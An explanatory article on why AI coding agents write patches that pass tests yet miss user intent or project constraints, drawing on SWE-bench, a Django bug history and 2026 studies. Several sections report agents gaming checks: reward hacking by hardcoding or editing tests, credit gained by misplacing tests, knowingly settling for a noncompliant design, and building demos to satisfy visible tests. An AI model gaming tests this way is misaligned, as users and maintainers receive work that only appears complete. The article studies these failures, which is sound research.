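# Why AI-written code that runs can still miss the user's intent and the project's rules

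## What it means for working code to miss its target

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write programs from a request in plain language. Their code often runs on the first try and passes its tests. Even then, it may do something other than what the user wanted or break a rule that the rest of the project depends on.

### How a model writes code

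A language model produces code the same way it produces prose, one token at a time. A token is typically a word or a piece of a word. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the example of "un", "believ" and "able". The model computes how likely each possible next token is, given the text so far. The software then draws one at random according to those odds, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

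A model on its own only turns text into text. It cannot edit a file, run a test or remember yesterday's session, as *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies those abilities. A coding agent is a language model that uses a harness to read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes this process as a loop. Before each step, the harness combines the standing instructions, the task and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with a request, such as opening a file or running the tests. The harness carries out the request and adds the output to the record, and the loop repeats until the model gives a final answer.

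All of this has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at one time. Whole files, search results, failed commands and long test logs all take up space, and the harness controls which text the model receives, as *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) explains. When a session grows too long, some harnesses use compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter summary so that work can continue. Many projects also keep a context file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, with standing instructions for agents.

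The work usually produces a patch, a set of changes to existing code. A developer or an agent submits the patch to the project as a pull request. A maintainer, who decides what goes into the project, reviews it and either merges or rejects it.

### Four standards for a patch

A patch can meet four standards. It can parse (be syntactically valid), pass the tests, do what the user meant, and respect the project's constraints. A patch that does not parse will also fail its tests, but otherwise meeting one standard guarantees little about the others.

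An invented example makes the differences visible. The manager of a small theatre asks a coding agent for a function, `unique_emails`, that removes duplicate addresses from the mailing list. The project has one test for it. Given Ann's address, Bob's address and Ann's address again, the function must return Ann's and then Bob's. The agent writes:

```python
def unique_emails(emails):
    return sorted(set(emails))
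```

In Python, `set` drops repeated items and `sorted` puts the rest in alphabetical order. The code parses, and the test passes because Ann happens to come before Bob in the alphabet as well as in the list. But the manager wanted to keep the order in which people signed up, since the first fifty get free tickets, and thinks of Ann@example.org and ann@example.org as one person. This function gives the tickets to people whose addresses start with A, and it may give Ann two. A second attempt does better:

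```python
def unique_emails(emails):
    seen = {}
    for email in emails:
        seen.setdefault(email.lower(), email)
    return list(seen.values())
```

This version ignores capitalization when it compares addresses, keeps the first spelling of each and preserves their order, which is what the manager meant. But suppose the rest of the project compares addresses through one shared function, `normalize_email`, so that the developers can change the rule in a single place. The new code has its own copy of the rule. This causes no problems today, but if the developers later extend `normalize_email` to strip stray spaces, the mailing list code will still treat an address with a leading space as a different person.

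A third version could call `normalize_email` and then sort the result. It would follow the project's rule but still give the tickets to the wrong people. An agent can also over-edit, which means changing more code than the task needs. Rewriting the sign-up form while adding this function would be an example.

### Intent, requirements and constraints

Intent is what the user wants the change to achieve, including requirements they didn't state but would insist on if asked. *Mind the Intent Gap* (2026) similarly distinguishes a team's intent, which is what its members agree on, from its stated intent, which is what they write down for a colleague or an agent. The gap is what they agreed on but didn't write down.

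A stated requirement appears in the request, the visible tests or the project's instructions to the model. An unstated requirement still applies, but it isn't written in anything the model received as its task. Sign-up order was an unstated requirement in the theatre example. *TestJack* (2026) argues that task writers omit what they expect any reader to infer, which is harmless as long as writer and reader share the same background. Some unstated requirements are fair to expect of a competent reader, but others are impossible to guess. As a rough rule, *TestJack* counts a requirement as inferable if most models in its trials met it without being told. If a patch fails on a requirement that no reader could infer, the request is at fault.

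Writing down every requirement in advance only partly solves the problem. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) argues that intent is partly tacit, that an obvious requirement may go unstated until code violates it, and that people revise what they want once they see a program run. If that is right, there is often no complete standard for checking a patch, and whether it missed the intent can depend on who is asked and when.

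A project constraint is a rule that any change to a codebase must respect, such as an architectural boundary, an error-handling policy or a naming convention. The rule that addresses are compared only through `normalize_email` is one example. Some constraints are conventions, which concern agreed practice rather than correct behaviour. If the theatre's developers label every function with the types of data it takes and returns, both versions above break that convention, though adding the labels wouldn't change how they run. The same rule is a stated requirement if it is in the context file and an unstated one if it appears only in an old discussion between reviewers.

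### Honest misses and gamed tests

None of the failures so far involves cheating. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) defines reward hacking as finding ways to pass the evaluation checks without completing the intended task, for instance by hardcoding the answers or changing the tests. The theatre's agent would have done this if it had written a function that recognised the test's list and returned the two expected addresses. Instead, it wrote a function that sorts the list, which was a real attempt at the task based on a wrong or incomplete idea of it.

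Telling the two apart requires evidence of what the agent did, and researchers define the boundary differently. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts any edit to the test files as hacking, even when the submitted answer is correct, but does not count reading them. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that wrote all seven tests a task called for but put them in a new file, although the grading criteria required an existing one. The agent got credit it had not earned, but there was too little evidence of deliberate exploitation to call it reward hacking.

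*Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) also describes a case between ignorance of a requirement and an attempt to fool the grader, which it calls specification satisficing. The agent considers a design that would meet the requirement, then settles for one that does not, for a reason it finds acceptable. In one such run, an agent built on DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote in its reasoning that its choice was "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". It then failed two of the task's 69 tests.

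### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Much of the evidence about coding agents comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real maintenance work, or from its descendants. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular open-source Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request) and that changed the project's tests. They then ran each pull request's tests on the code without and then with the rest of its changes, and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. They also dropped tasks that would not install or run properly, which left 2,294 tasks.

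For each task, the model receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the codebase as it stood before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines. It does not receive the tests from the original pull request, which serve as hidden tests for grading its code. *Switch-SWE* (2026) defines two kinds of test. A fail-to-pass test fails on the old code and passes with the reference fix. A pass-to-pass test passes in both states and so checks that a patch has not broken what already worked. An issue counts as resolved when the agent produces a test-passing patch, one that applies and passes all the tests of both kinds, whether or not a reviewer has read it.

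Those tests vary in how much they cover. In the original benchmark, the median task has 51 tests that check existing behaviour, but only 40% of tasks have two or more fail-to-pass tests. In the other 60%, a single test checks whether the code does what the person who filed the issue wanted.

Agents have become very good at meeting this standard. The best model that Jimenez and colleagues tried in 2023 resolved 1.96% of the issues. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports a top score of 97.00% as of September 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people checked for clear descriptions and reliable tests. The score comes from the tracking site vals.ai, which has archived the benchmark as saturated. The two figures come from different task sets, and *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) shows that some tests check for details the issue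 never mentions. Even so, the rise is large enough that the test results barely distinguish the best systems.

### The Django duplicate-rows case

*Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a bug in Django, a widely used Python framework for building websites, to introduce SWE-Shield, its benchmark of design rules drawn from code reviews. Django's own records contain more of the bug's history.

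Django can turn a link between two database tables into a drop-down list on a web form, and the `limit_choices_to` setting restricts the options in that list. In *limit_choices_to on a ForeignKey can render duplicate options in formfield*, Wesseling reported that the same option could appear more than once when the restriction involved a join. A join combines tables and produces one row for every match, so an item that matches twice appears twice. In a later ticket on Django's tracker, a user described an order form that listed one warehouse twice and crashed on saving because the code expected a single warehouse and found two.

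The first fix, Wesseling's *limit_ForeignKey.3.patch*, only changed the line that fetches the options, adding a call to `distinct()`, which tells the database to drop repeated rows. The patch passed the tests, and the Django developer Luke Plant committed it after a feature freeze had delayed it.

To drop repeated rows, however, a database must compare them, and it cannot compare every kind of data. In *Distinct queries will cause errors with some custom model fields*, a user named urandom reported that the PostgreSQL database threw an error whenever a table had a column of its "point" type, which holds coordinates. Another developer found that Oracle's database refused such queries on tables with long text fields. On the developers' mailing list, Rekucki suggested removing duplicates among the rows' ID numbers alone, which another developer expected to work but to be slower. Magee thought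 that with so little time left they might have to roll back the fix and live with the older bug. Plant rolled it back shortly before the release of Django 1.3.

The bug then stayed open for more than nine years. Wesseling tried removing the duplicates in Python instead of in the database, and in September 2011 a Django developer objected to the design. The same developer noticed that no test reproduced the failure that led to the rollback. Wesseling replied that the case was hard to test. According to Django's mailing-list copy of the ticket (from 2011), a new pull request arrived in August 2020. Yu and colleagues recount that its reviewers considered `distinct()`, the Python method `dict.fromkeys()` and a database query built with `Exists()`, and chose the `Exists()` query. Maintainers merged the pull request on 27 October 2020.

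`Exists()` removes the cause of the problem by checking only whether each possible option has at least one match, so an option appears in the list at most once, however many matches it has. The database never needs to compare whole rows. But Achtemichuk (2021), in *MySQL performance regression in forms.models.apply_limit_choices_to_to_formfield*, reported that the new query took about 25 seconds on a table of 3.4 million users in MySQL 5.7. A maintainer could not reproduce the slowdown on MySQL 8.0 and closed the report.

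This issue is also a SWE-bench task. Yu and colleagues gave it to Live-SWE-agent, a coding agent running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then one of the most advanced models. The agent wrote `distinct()`. Its code passed every test, so the issue counted as resolved under the benchmark's rules.

The patch parsed, passed the tests and removed the duplicates described in the issue. But it broke a requirement, not mentioned in the issue, that forms keep working with the databases and field types Django's users rely on. This requirement is more than a convention, because breaking it causes errors on real websites. Yu and colleagues conclude that Django would not accept the patch. Nobody submitted it, so this is an inference, but a strong one, because Django had already withdrawn the same fix. The mistake is not unique to AI, since experienced developers had made it earlier, also with passing tests.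 By the time the agent made it, though, the argument against `distinct()` was public, in the ticket's comments and the rollback message. The issue's description did not include that argument, and the benchmark's tests did not check for the problem.

A better test could have caught this patch, for example one that builds a form from a PostgreSQL table with a "point" column. Yu and colleagues accept that wider test coverage helps, but they doubt that it is enough. They list the use of f-strings, one of several ways to insert values into text in Python, among the rules that reviewers enforce. A program that breaks that rule can produce the same output as one that follows it, so a test that checks only the output will pass both.

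## Explanations from how models are trained and prompted

When a good patch and a bad one pass the same tests, we can't tell from the tests why an agent wrote the bad one. Researchers and programmers have proposed five explanations, based on sources that include the statistics of source code, a 1985 essay about human programmers, and recent reports on the training of coding models. More than one can be true of the same patch, but each implies a prediction that an experiment could disprove.

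### Many programs fit one request

A request in plain language rarely determines a program, as the theatre manager's request for `unique_emails` showed. This is underdetermination: the words leave several programs open, and the model writes one that is typical for such words. A short formula describes the odds of getting a particular program:

P(program | request) = Σ P(intent | request) × P(program | request, intent)

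The sum runs over everything the user might mean. Each term multiplies an intent's weight, given the words of the request, by the probability that the model would write this program for that intent. Models do not work through a list of intents one by one, but the formula usefully describes their output.

Suppose 70% of the people who ask a model to "Check if two words have the same characters" want to know whether the words are anagrams, and the other 30% only care which letters appear, not how often. A model that programs flawlessly and chooses between these two meanings in the same proportions will still give the second group the wrong function 70% of the time. If the software always takes the model's most likely output instead of drawing at random, that group will get the wrong function every time.

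In *A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-Coder on 2,268 small problems in Python and Java. They looked for the causes of non-syntactic mistakes, meaning code that compiled but then crashed or failed a test. In one case, a model counted how often each letter occurred when the benchmark wanted only the set of letters. They attributed 56.19% of the mistakes to misleading wording in the problem, 21.26% to poor or too few examples and 4.44% to a misleading function name. One task called for deleting every element that appears more than once, but the function was named `remove_duplicates`. GPT-4 kept one copy of each element, as most functions with that name would, and got it right once the researchers changed the name.

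To confirm a cause, Chen and colleagues changed the suspect part of the problem and asked the model again, and they accepted the cause only if the new code passed every test. This is stronger evidence than reading failed programs alone. But their new wording for the letters problem, "the same set of unique characters", adds a requirement that was missing from the original. The model's first answer counts as a mistake only because the benchmark's author had one reading in mind. The models are also old, and the problems are single functions that don't belong to a larger project.

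Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, did a similar exercise with newer models and real projects. They gave Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 three attempts each at 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Of the 900 attempts, 243 failed, and they assigned each failure one root cause. The largest group, 90 failures, came from incomplete or badly chosen fixes. Another 44 came from misreading the problem or lacking knowledge of its domain. In 40 more, the patch was plausible but failed the tests over a rigid format or a requirement that the issue had not mentioned. For example, one Django issue reported a crash with a `TypeError`, but the hidden test also required the code to handle a `ValueError`. Because the study classified only patches that failed their tests, it helps explain how models miss requirements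 but does not measure how often a patch that passes its tests misses one.

A model is more likely to miss a requirement when more of them are unstated. Suppose a project has ten constraints that the request does not mention, and the model meets each by default 90% of the time. If the constraints are independent, the chance of meeting all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so about two patches in three would violate at least one. For 90% of patches to meet all ten, the model would have to meet each constraint about 99% of the time.

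Assuming that the rules are met or missed independently is unrealistic, though. An agent that opens the right neighbouring file may pick up its naming, logging and error handling together, and an agent that puts new code in the wrong module may break several rules with one decision. Suppose the model meets each rule 99% of the time in half of its tasks and 81% of the time in the other half, where the project is less familiar. The average is still 90%, but about 51% of patches now meet all ten rules, if misses are independent within each half. Rules can also conflict, as when one calls for small patches and another for moving shared code into a common module. In the extreme case, every patch breaks exactly one rule, with the violations spread evenly across the ten, and no patch meets them all. An average of 90% is therefore compatible with anywhere from 0% to 90% of patches being fully compliant.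 The 35% figure is an illustration of how small misses can add up, not an estimate.

If the main cause is that requests leave requirements unstated, adding one sentence that states the missing requirement should prevent most failures to meet it. Repeated attempts at the same vague request should produce code based on several different interpretations, and failures should be rare when the user wants the usual thing.

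### Common habits and local practice

What is usual in code at large may be unusual in a given project. The evidence for this goes back to Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, who asked how predictable code is. They used n-gram models, which predict each token from the few tokens before it by counting how often such sequences occurred in a body of training text. Their measure was cross-entropy, the average surprise per token:

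H = −(1/n) Σ log₂ P(token | preceding tokens)

A cross-entropy of 2 bits means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens, and 8 bits corresponds to 256. With long enough sequences, English text had a cross-entropy of a little under 8 bits. The Java projects had much lower values, in some cases under 2, because people write code that is more repetitive than their prose.

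Java's simpler grammar does not fully explain why Java code is easier to predict than English. Hindle and colleagues trained a model on each of ten Java projects and tested it on the other nine. They also trained a model on 90% of a project's lines and tested it on the remaining 10%. The model trained on the same project always predicted better, even for projects of about 62,000 lines. Since all ten projects share Java's grammar, each must also have regularities of its own, which Hindle and colleagues describe as its vocabulary and its particular patterns of loops, field access and method calls.

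Regularities can be narrower still. Certain sequences recur within a few files and hardly anywhere else, a property called localness, and an ordinary n-gram model fails to exploit them. Adding a cache, a second set of counts taken from nearby code, improves the model's predictions considerably. Hellendoorn and Devanbu (2017) describe the pattern as nested, meaning that structures involving a local name repeat inside the part of the program where that name applies, so a good model has to update its predictions as the programmer moves between parts.

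A large language model learns general coding conventions in training, from the code of many projects. If a project wasn't in its training data, the model can learn that project's conventions only from the text in its context window. As a rough illustration, suppose that 95% of public code uses a form that this project never uses. If the model's prediction weighted local code at 0.9 and public code at 0.1, it would write that form 0.1 × 95% = 9.5% of the time. The theatre's second function fits this account, because calling `lower()` is a common way to ignore capitals when comparing addresses, while `normalize_email` was that project's own way.

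Models can carry conventions from one programming language into another, as well as from one project into another. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model wrote Python code that split a text with a pattern such as "full stop or question mark". Java's `split` accepts such patterns, but Python's ordinary `split` method does not. Chen and colleagues traced 5.71% of the mistakes to faulty knowledge of this kind from training.

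The n-gram results show that local practice is measurable, but not how strongly it influences today's models, which can take in far more of a project than the previous few tokens. Token counts are also a poor guide to some project constraints. For example, if the user interface must never call the database directly, the code will contain no such calls, and the rule is hard to infer from their absence in a handful of files.

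An experiment could isolate the effect of habit by giving an agent the same task in two copies of a project, identical except that one follows a common convention and the other a rare one. If general habits cause the misses, the agent should break the rare convention more often, and the gap should shrink as the agent sees more code that follows that convention.

### Knowledge outside the code

Reading more of the project might not be enough. Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that the main product of programming is knowledge in the programmers' heads, with the code and its documentation as by-products. He called this knowledge a theory in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense, meaning that someone who has it can do a thing well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. On Naur's account, a programmer who has the theory of a program knows how its parts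 correspond to things in the real world, why each part is as it is, and how to fit in a new demand. He thought no set of rules could capture how to fit in a new demand, because that depends on noticing that the demand resembles something the program already does.

His main example is a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a computer. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. Group B received the full annotated code, extensive written design discussions and personal advice from group A. In several major cases, group B still proposed additions that ignored the compiler's existing facilities and would have destroyed its simplicity. Members of group A spotted the problem at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing design. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without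 group A's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but additions of many kinds had made it useless.

Naur concluded that a programmer can usually make a given change in many ways, "all correct" in their behaviour, but that some fit the program's theory while others are patches stuck onto it. This now reads like a description of patches that pass tests. He also concluded that rebuilding the theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible".

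Naur's argument rests on experience, either his own or that of people he knew, rather than on a controlled comparison. In the compiler story, group B had documentation that discussed the neglected facilities at length but failed to see where it applied. Putting the right documents into a model's context window might therefore not be enough either.

Projects now record far more than code. *CommitDistill* (2026) notes that years of commit messages (developers' notes on each change), pull-request discussions, issue threads and design documents together hold much hard-won knowledge. Django's record of its trouble with `distinct()` is an example. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) presents a system that gathers a project's norms from its repository before any task begins and checks the stored history of changes when the other evidence doesn't settle a question.

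A commit preserves the final change, but according to *Lore* (2026), the rejected alternatives, the reasons for rejecting them and the constraints behind the decision are usually lost. Developers could prevent some of this loss by writing that information down, and *Lore* proposes that they do so in commit messages. But recorded explanations can be wrong or out of date. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that an agent with access to a project's history may not use it effectively, and proposes training agents on both useful and misleading history so they learn when to rely on it.

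Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAXIS*, came close to testing Naur's claim. They gave an agent built on DeepSeek-V3.2 tasks from specialised codebases, and it solved 19.1% of them on the first attempt. Giving it the source of all the code that the correct solution depended on raised that to about 23%, a relative gain of only 19.9%. Adding the agent's own summaries of what that code required brought a further relative gain of 4.8%.

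In one failure, the agent had to set up a system that retrieves relevant passages of text. The system compares passages with search queries by turning both into lists of numbers. The project wrapped each query in a fixed template before converting it, so the passages needed the same template for the numbers to be comparable. The agent converted the passages without the template. Its code ran without an error but failed every test, partly for this reason. No document said that passages needed the template, but the query half of the code used it, so a reader who compared the two halves could have inferred the rule.

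Jiang, Zhang and colleagues go on to use that kind of evidence. They delete the bodies of existing functions, have an agent rewrite them, run both versions on the same inputs and turn the differences into notes for later tasks. This improved on the best competing method by 16.7% in relative terms. An agent can therefore recover some unwritten knowledge by practice, without meeting the original team, which counts against the strict form of Naur's claim. But because the agent is comparing new code with what the program already does, it cannot learn this way why the developers chose that behaviour, or what they would want from a feature that does not exist yet.

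*In defense of understanding the theory of the program* (2026) defends Naur against Sean Goedecke, who had suggested that a program's theory can be recovered and that programmers must sometimes work without one. Goedecke finds that working with several agents at once shows how much mental models matter, but he argues that every mental model leaves out detail. For example, a programmer may understand a system but not the operating system beneath it. The question is then how much of the theory a particular change requires.

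If missing knowledge is the main cause, giving agents access to more of the code should help only a little, while answers from an experienced maintainer should help much more. Newcomers to a project should also make many of the same mistakes as agents.

### Rewards that depend only on tests

Training may also leave a model with no reason to prefer the patch a maintainer would choose. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, some procedure scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, describe a standard recipe for software agents in which the score depends on whether the final patch passes every hidden test:

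R = o₁ × o₂ × … × oₘ

Each o is 1 if the patch passes that test and 0 if it fails, so a single failure makes the whole reward 0.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at the theatre's function. One calls `normalize_email` and passes, one contains its own copy of the rule and passes, and two fail. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. A common method, which Xu and colleagues also use, subtracts the average of the other rewards from each reward. Each passing attempt gets 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and each failing one gets 0 − 2/3 = −2/3. Training encourages the two passing versions equally, although only one follows the project's rule. If all four attempts pass, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, even if three of the four broke the rule. If the model initially writes its own copy far more often than it calls the shared function, more of the passing attempts will contain the copy,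 and training may entrench it.

A finer score does not solve this, because no score that uses only the test results of finished patches can separate two patches with the same results. A reward for the share of tests passed gives both patches full marks, and so does the scoring rule in *CodeLift*, which gives more weight to tests that few attempts pass. In *Needle in the Repo* (2026), for example, agents had to extend an addition function to new types of number in three steps. One agent wrote a separate copy of the function for each type, and its code passed every functional test. Only an added check on the structure of the code caught the copying.

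The argument applies most strongly to rules that don't affect the results the tests check. Where a convention makes code more likely to work, rewards based on tests will favour it indirectly. For example, if some of the theatre's hidden tests included addresses with stray spaces, and `normalize_email` removed the spaces, code that called it would be more likely to pass and be rewarded.

Some published training methods judge code by whether it passes tests. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* reports that two training pipelines, SWE-Gym and SWE-smith, use test outcomes to select successful runs. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models describes building training tasks from GitHub pull requests and basing rewards on whether the code passes tests. The team acknowledges that unit tests cover only "a thin layer of intent", and that a task's real requirements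 may depend on offline discussions, project conventions or maintainers' expectations. It therefore filters out tasks whose instructions are unclear or do not match their tests. This makes the reward more reliable, but it may also remove some tasks that could teach a model to infer unstated requirements.

Tests are no longer the only source of reward. The Qwen team also uses detailed scoring guides for web interfaces, automated agents that inspect finished code, and feedback from users, which it calls the most faithful signal. Training on user feedback raised the result on one private benchmark by 13.3 percentage points. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a main reward based on the tests supplied with each task, plus others, including one for finding the right files. It also lists faults in how an agent works, such as failing to run relevant tests after a fix. Those additions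 mostly concern how an agent reaches its answer, and it could satisfy them while breaking a naming convention. None of these documents describes how Anthropic, OpenAI or Google train their models.

Agents sometimes behave as the explanation predicts. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes agents that had to deliver a software library. When they could consult the tests as they worked, they put the tested behaviour into a throwaway demonstration and left the library unused or missing. This fits a habit of satisfying whatever gets checked, but because the agents could see the tests, the cause could lie in the task's set-up as much as in training. Agents without the tests built too little of the library, which such a habit does not readily explain.

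A cleaner experiment would compare one model before and after training that uses test results as the reward. If this reward causes the problem, the pass rate should rise while compliance with rules the tests don't check stays flat, and adding those rules to the reward should raise compliance.

### Instructions a model overlooks or overrides

A model can break a rule even when the rule is stated clearly in its context window. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026), which presents a system that turns written rules into automatic checks, describes two ways this happens. The model may overlook the instruction while generating the code (an omission), or it may give more weight to common patterns in nearby code or to finishing the immediate task (an override).

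Models overlook rules because of attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the earlier text when it computes each new token. The model has to weigh a one-line rule against everything else in its context window. Chen and colleagues found a small example in a problem about counting vowels, where "y" counted only at the end of a word. The model misapplied the rule when it came late in the problem and applied it correctly when the researchers moved the same sentence earlier. They attributed 4.12% of the mistakes to position, in problems far shorter than the input to a coding agent.

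Overriding a rule looks the same in the finished patch. Suppose the theatre's context file requires agents to compare addresses only through `normalize_email`, but a dozen older files call `lower()` directly. An agent that has just read those files may copy them. Local code helps a model learn a project's habits, but here the model would learn the wrong one. Copying the older files may even be reasonable, since people who work on old code often match what surrounds it, and a context file can be out of date.

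Sharma illustrates both problems with the instruction file for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. One rule in the file is to omit the parentheses around a lone parameter in a certain kind of short function. Sharma expects an agent to write them anyway, because they are common in other projects. In another example, an agent might put a general tool for handling file paths beside the code that needs it, although the tool belongs in the editor's foundation layer. Sharma constructed these scenarios after conversations in which an agent did not reliably apply the file's rules. They clarify the distinction but don't show how often either problem occurs.

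Models can also rely too heavily on text in the context window. Jiang, Huang and colleagues traced 27 of the 243 failures they studied, nine for each model, to misleading hints in an issue or to old notes in the code. In one case, a user reported a problem with the thresholds that scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, uses to draw a curve, and suggested capping them at 1. Gemini 3 Pro based its fix on the cap. The project's developers instead set the first threshold to infinity, which guarantees that the curve starts where it should.

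Both kinds of failure occur when the model has the relevant text, but sometimes it doesn't. In a Django task from the same study, the models added a new option to the main set of database rules but missed a related class for PostgreSQL in a separate folder. In long sessions, compaction can also remove an early instruction. Neither case is evidence of how well a model uses the text it has.

Two changes to the input would show whether the model overlooked a rule or followed conflicting code nearby instead. If it overlooked the rule, repeating the rule or moving it somewhere more prominent should help. Rewriting the nearby code to follow the rule should help more if the model was copying that code. Asking the model afterwards to recite the rule is weaker evidence, because the question draws its attention to the rule.

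### Telling the explanations apart

Nearly all of these explanations fit the agent's `distinct()` patch for Django. The request was incomplete, the patch followed a common habit, the relevant reasons were recorded elsewhere, and it passed every test. A single patch can rarely show which cause mattered. Experiments that change one thing at a time are more likely to, because the explanations predict different results.

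| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Many programs fit the request | Stating the missing requirement removes most misses on it | Misses continue after a clear statement |
| General habits outweigh local practice | Agents break unusual conventions more often than common ones | Agents break both equally often |
| Some knowledge lies outside the code | More code helps little, and a maintainer's answers help much more | Agents with only the code do as well as experienced maintainers |
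| Rewards depend only on tests | Training on tests raises pass rates but not compliance with unchecked rules | Compliance rises along with the pass rate |
| The model overlooks an instruction | Moving or repeating the instruction helps | Its position and repetition make no difference |
| Nearby code overrides an instruction | Making nearby code follow the rule helps more than repeating the rule | Nearby code makes no difference |

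## Experiments that leave a requirement unstated

Researchers can test whether models miss requirements because users leave them out by deleting a requirement from a complete request and grading the code as if the requirement were still there. Models often fail these tests. How to interpret the failures depends on whether a competent reader could have worked out the missing requirement from the request or the project.

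### The intent violation rate

In *DevIntent*, Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026) applied this method to 49 problems from HumanEval+, a collection of short Python exercises. For each problem, they wrote a clarified request that states every requirement, then removed some requirements to make an ambiguous request. A visible test checks the requirements that remain, and up to three hidden tests check the ones that were removed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each wrote five solutions per problem from the ambiguous request.

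The intent violation rate (IVR) for a problem is the share of apparently successful solutions that break a removed requirement:

IVR = (solutions that pass the visible test but fail a hidden test) / (solutions that pass the visible test)

If all five solutions to a problem pass the visible test and two fail a hidden one, the rate is 2/5, or 40%. The overall rate is the average across problems, excluding the few where no solution passed the visible test.

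Sonnet 4.6 passed the visible tests 94.3% of the time and had an overall IVR of 54.5% (95% confidence interval 40.4–68.1%). GPT-4.1 passed them 92.7% of the time and had an IVR of 63.5% (50.0–76.5%). The intervals are wide because there were so few problems, and they overlap, so the experiment doesn't show that either model is better.

Few problems had rates near these averages. On 25 of the 47 problems that counted for Sonnet 4.6, every solution that passed the visible test broke a hidden requirement. On 20 problems none did, and on two only some did. For GPT-4.1, all did on 27 problems, none on 15 and some on four. Those 27 included all 25 from Sonnet 4.6, so the problem predicts whether a solution will break a hidden requirement far better than the choice between these two models does.

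Five attempts are too few to show that a model would always make the same choice. A model that broke a requirement 90% of the time would break it in all five attempts 59% of the time. But if two choices were equally likely on each attempt, all five attempts would agree only about 6% of the time, so these models have strong default readings. That counts against the prediction that repeated attempts at a vague request would spread over several interpretations. A user who runs the same request again will therefore usually get the same misreading.

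Two of the problems have an unstated requirement that the results be in ascending order. Both models missed it every time on HumanEval/34, where the task is to find the unique elements in a list, but met it every time on HumanEval/25, where the task is to find the prime factors of a number. The usual way to find prime factors is to try small divisors first, which produces them in ascending order anyway, whereas removing duplicates from a list doesn't sort it. The models' success on HumanEval/25 is therefore no evidence that they inferred what the user wanted.

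The theatre manager could have made the same request as HumanEval/34 and still wanted the original order kept. On most lists, no function could satisfy both people. A model that wrote the function the manager wanted would have an IVR of 100% on this problem.

### Requirements that no one could guess

Some of the hidden requirements are impossible to infer. In HumanEval/161, the ambiguous request is to swap the case of each letter and leave other characters unchanged. The clarified request adds that a string with no letters should be reversed. A model that follows the ambiguous request exactly will return `1234` unchanged and fail the hidden test, which requires `4321`. In HumanEval/88, the ambiguous request is for a sorted copy of a list, and the hidden requirement is to sort in descending order if the first and last elements add up to an even number. Both models failed both problems every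 time.

The IVR counts these failures the same way as failures to infer something a careful programmer would have thought of. Haing and colleagues did not sort their requirements by how guessable they were, so we can't tell which failures came from neglect and which from missing information. They acknowledge that the requests and tests reflect one annotator's judgement, and they present the IVR as a relative measure.

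Haing and colleagues confirmed that the reference solutions pass every test, but they did not run the two models on the clarified requests, so we don't know how many failures would disappear if the requirement were stated. Most probably would, because the exercises are short. It is also unclear whether the models saw the visible test. They did according to the paper's text, but the prompt template in the appendix contains only the request. The IVR is best understood as how often a model's usual reading of a shortened request differs from what one annotator had in mind.

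To avoid this problem, *Relic* (2026), a paper on systems of cooperating agents, offers the rule that a benchmark may hide its test cases but not its requirements. Suppose a specification calls for a program that reads two data formats, JSON and CSV. It is fair to test the program on a JSON file that the agent has never seen, but not on a YAML file, because the specification doesn't mention that format.

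### Resolvable ambiguity and true underspecification

Benchmarks made from real projects often test for requirements that the task description leaves out, because developers write tests to check their own change, not every valid way of making it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each task, and the review found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of all the tasks reviewed, the tests demanded a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for behaviour that the description did not mention.

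One flawed task concerns Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name doesn't appear in the description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. Another flawed task comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. The original pull request fixed three bugs in one function, and its tests check all three, but the task describes only one.

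The 59.4% covers only the tasks the engineers looked at, which were hard for o3, and amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If all 82 were impossible without inside knowledge, no agent could honestly score above about 84%. Yet the top score of 97% leaves at most 15 tasks unsolved, so the agent with that score must have passed at least 67 of the 82.

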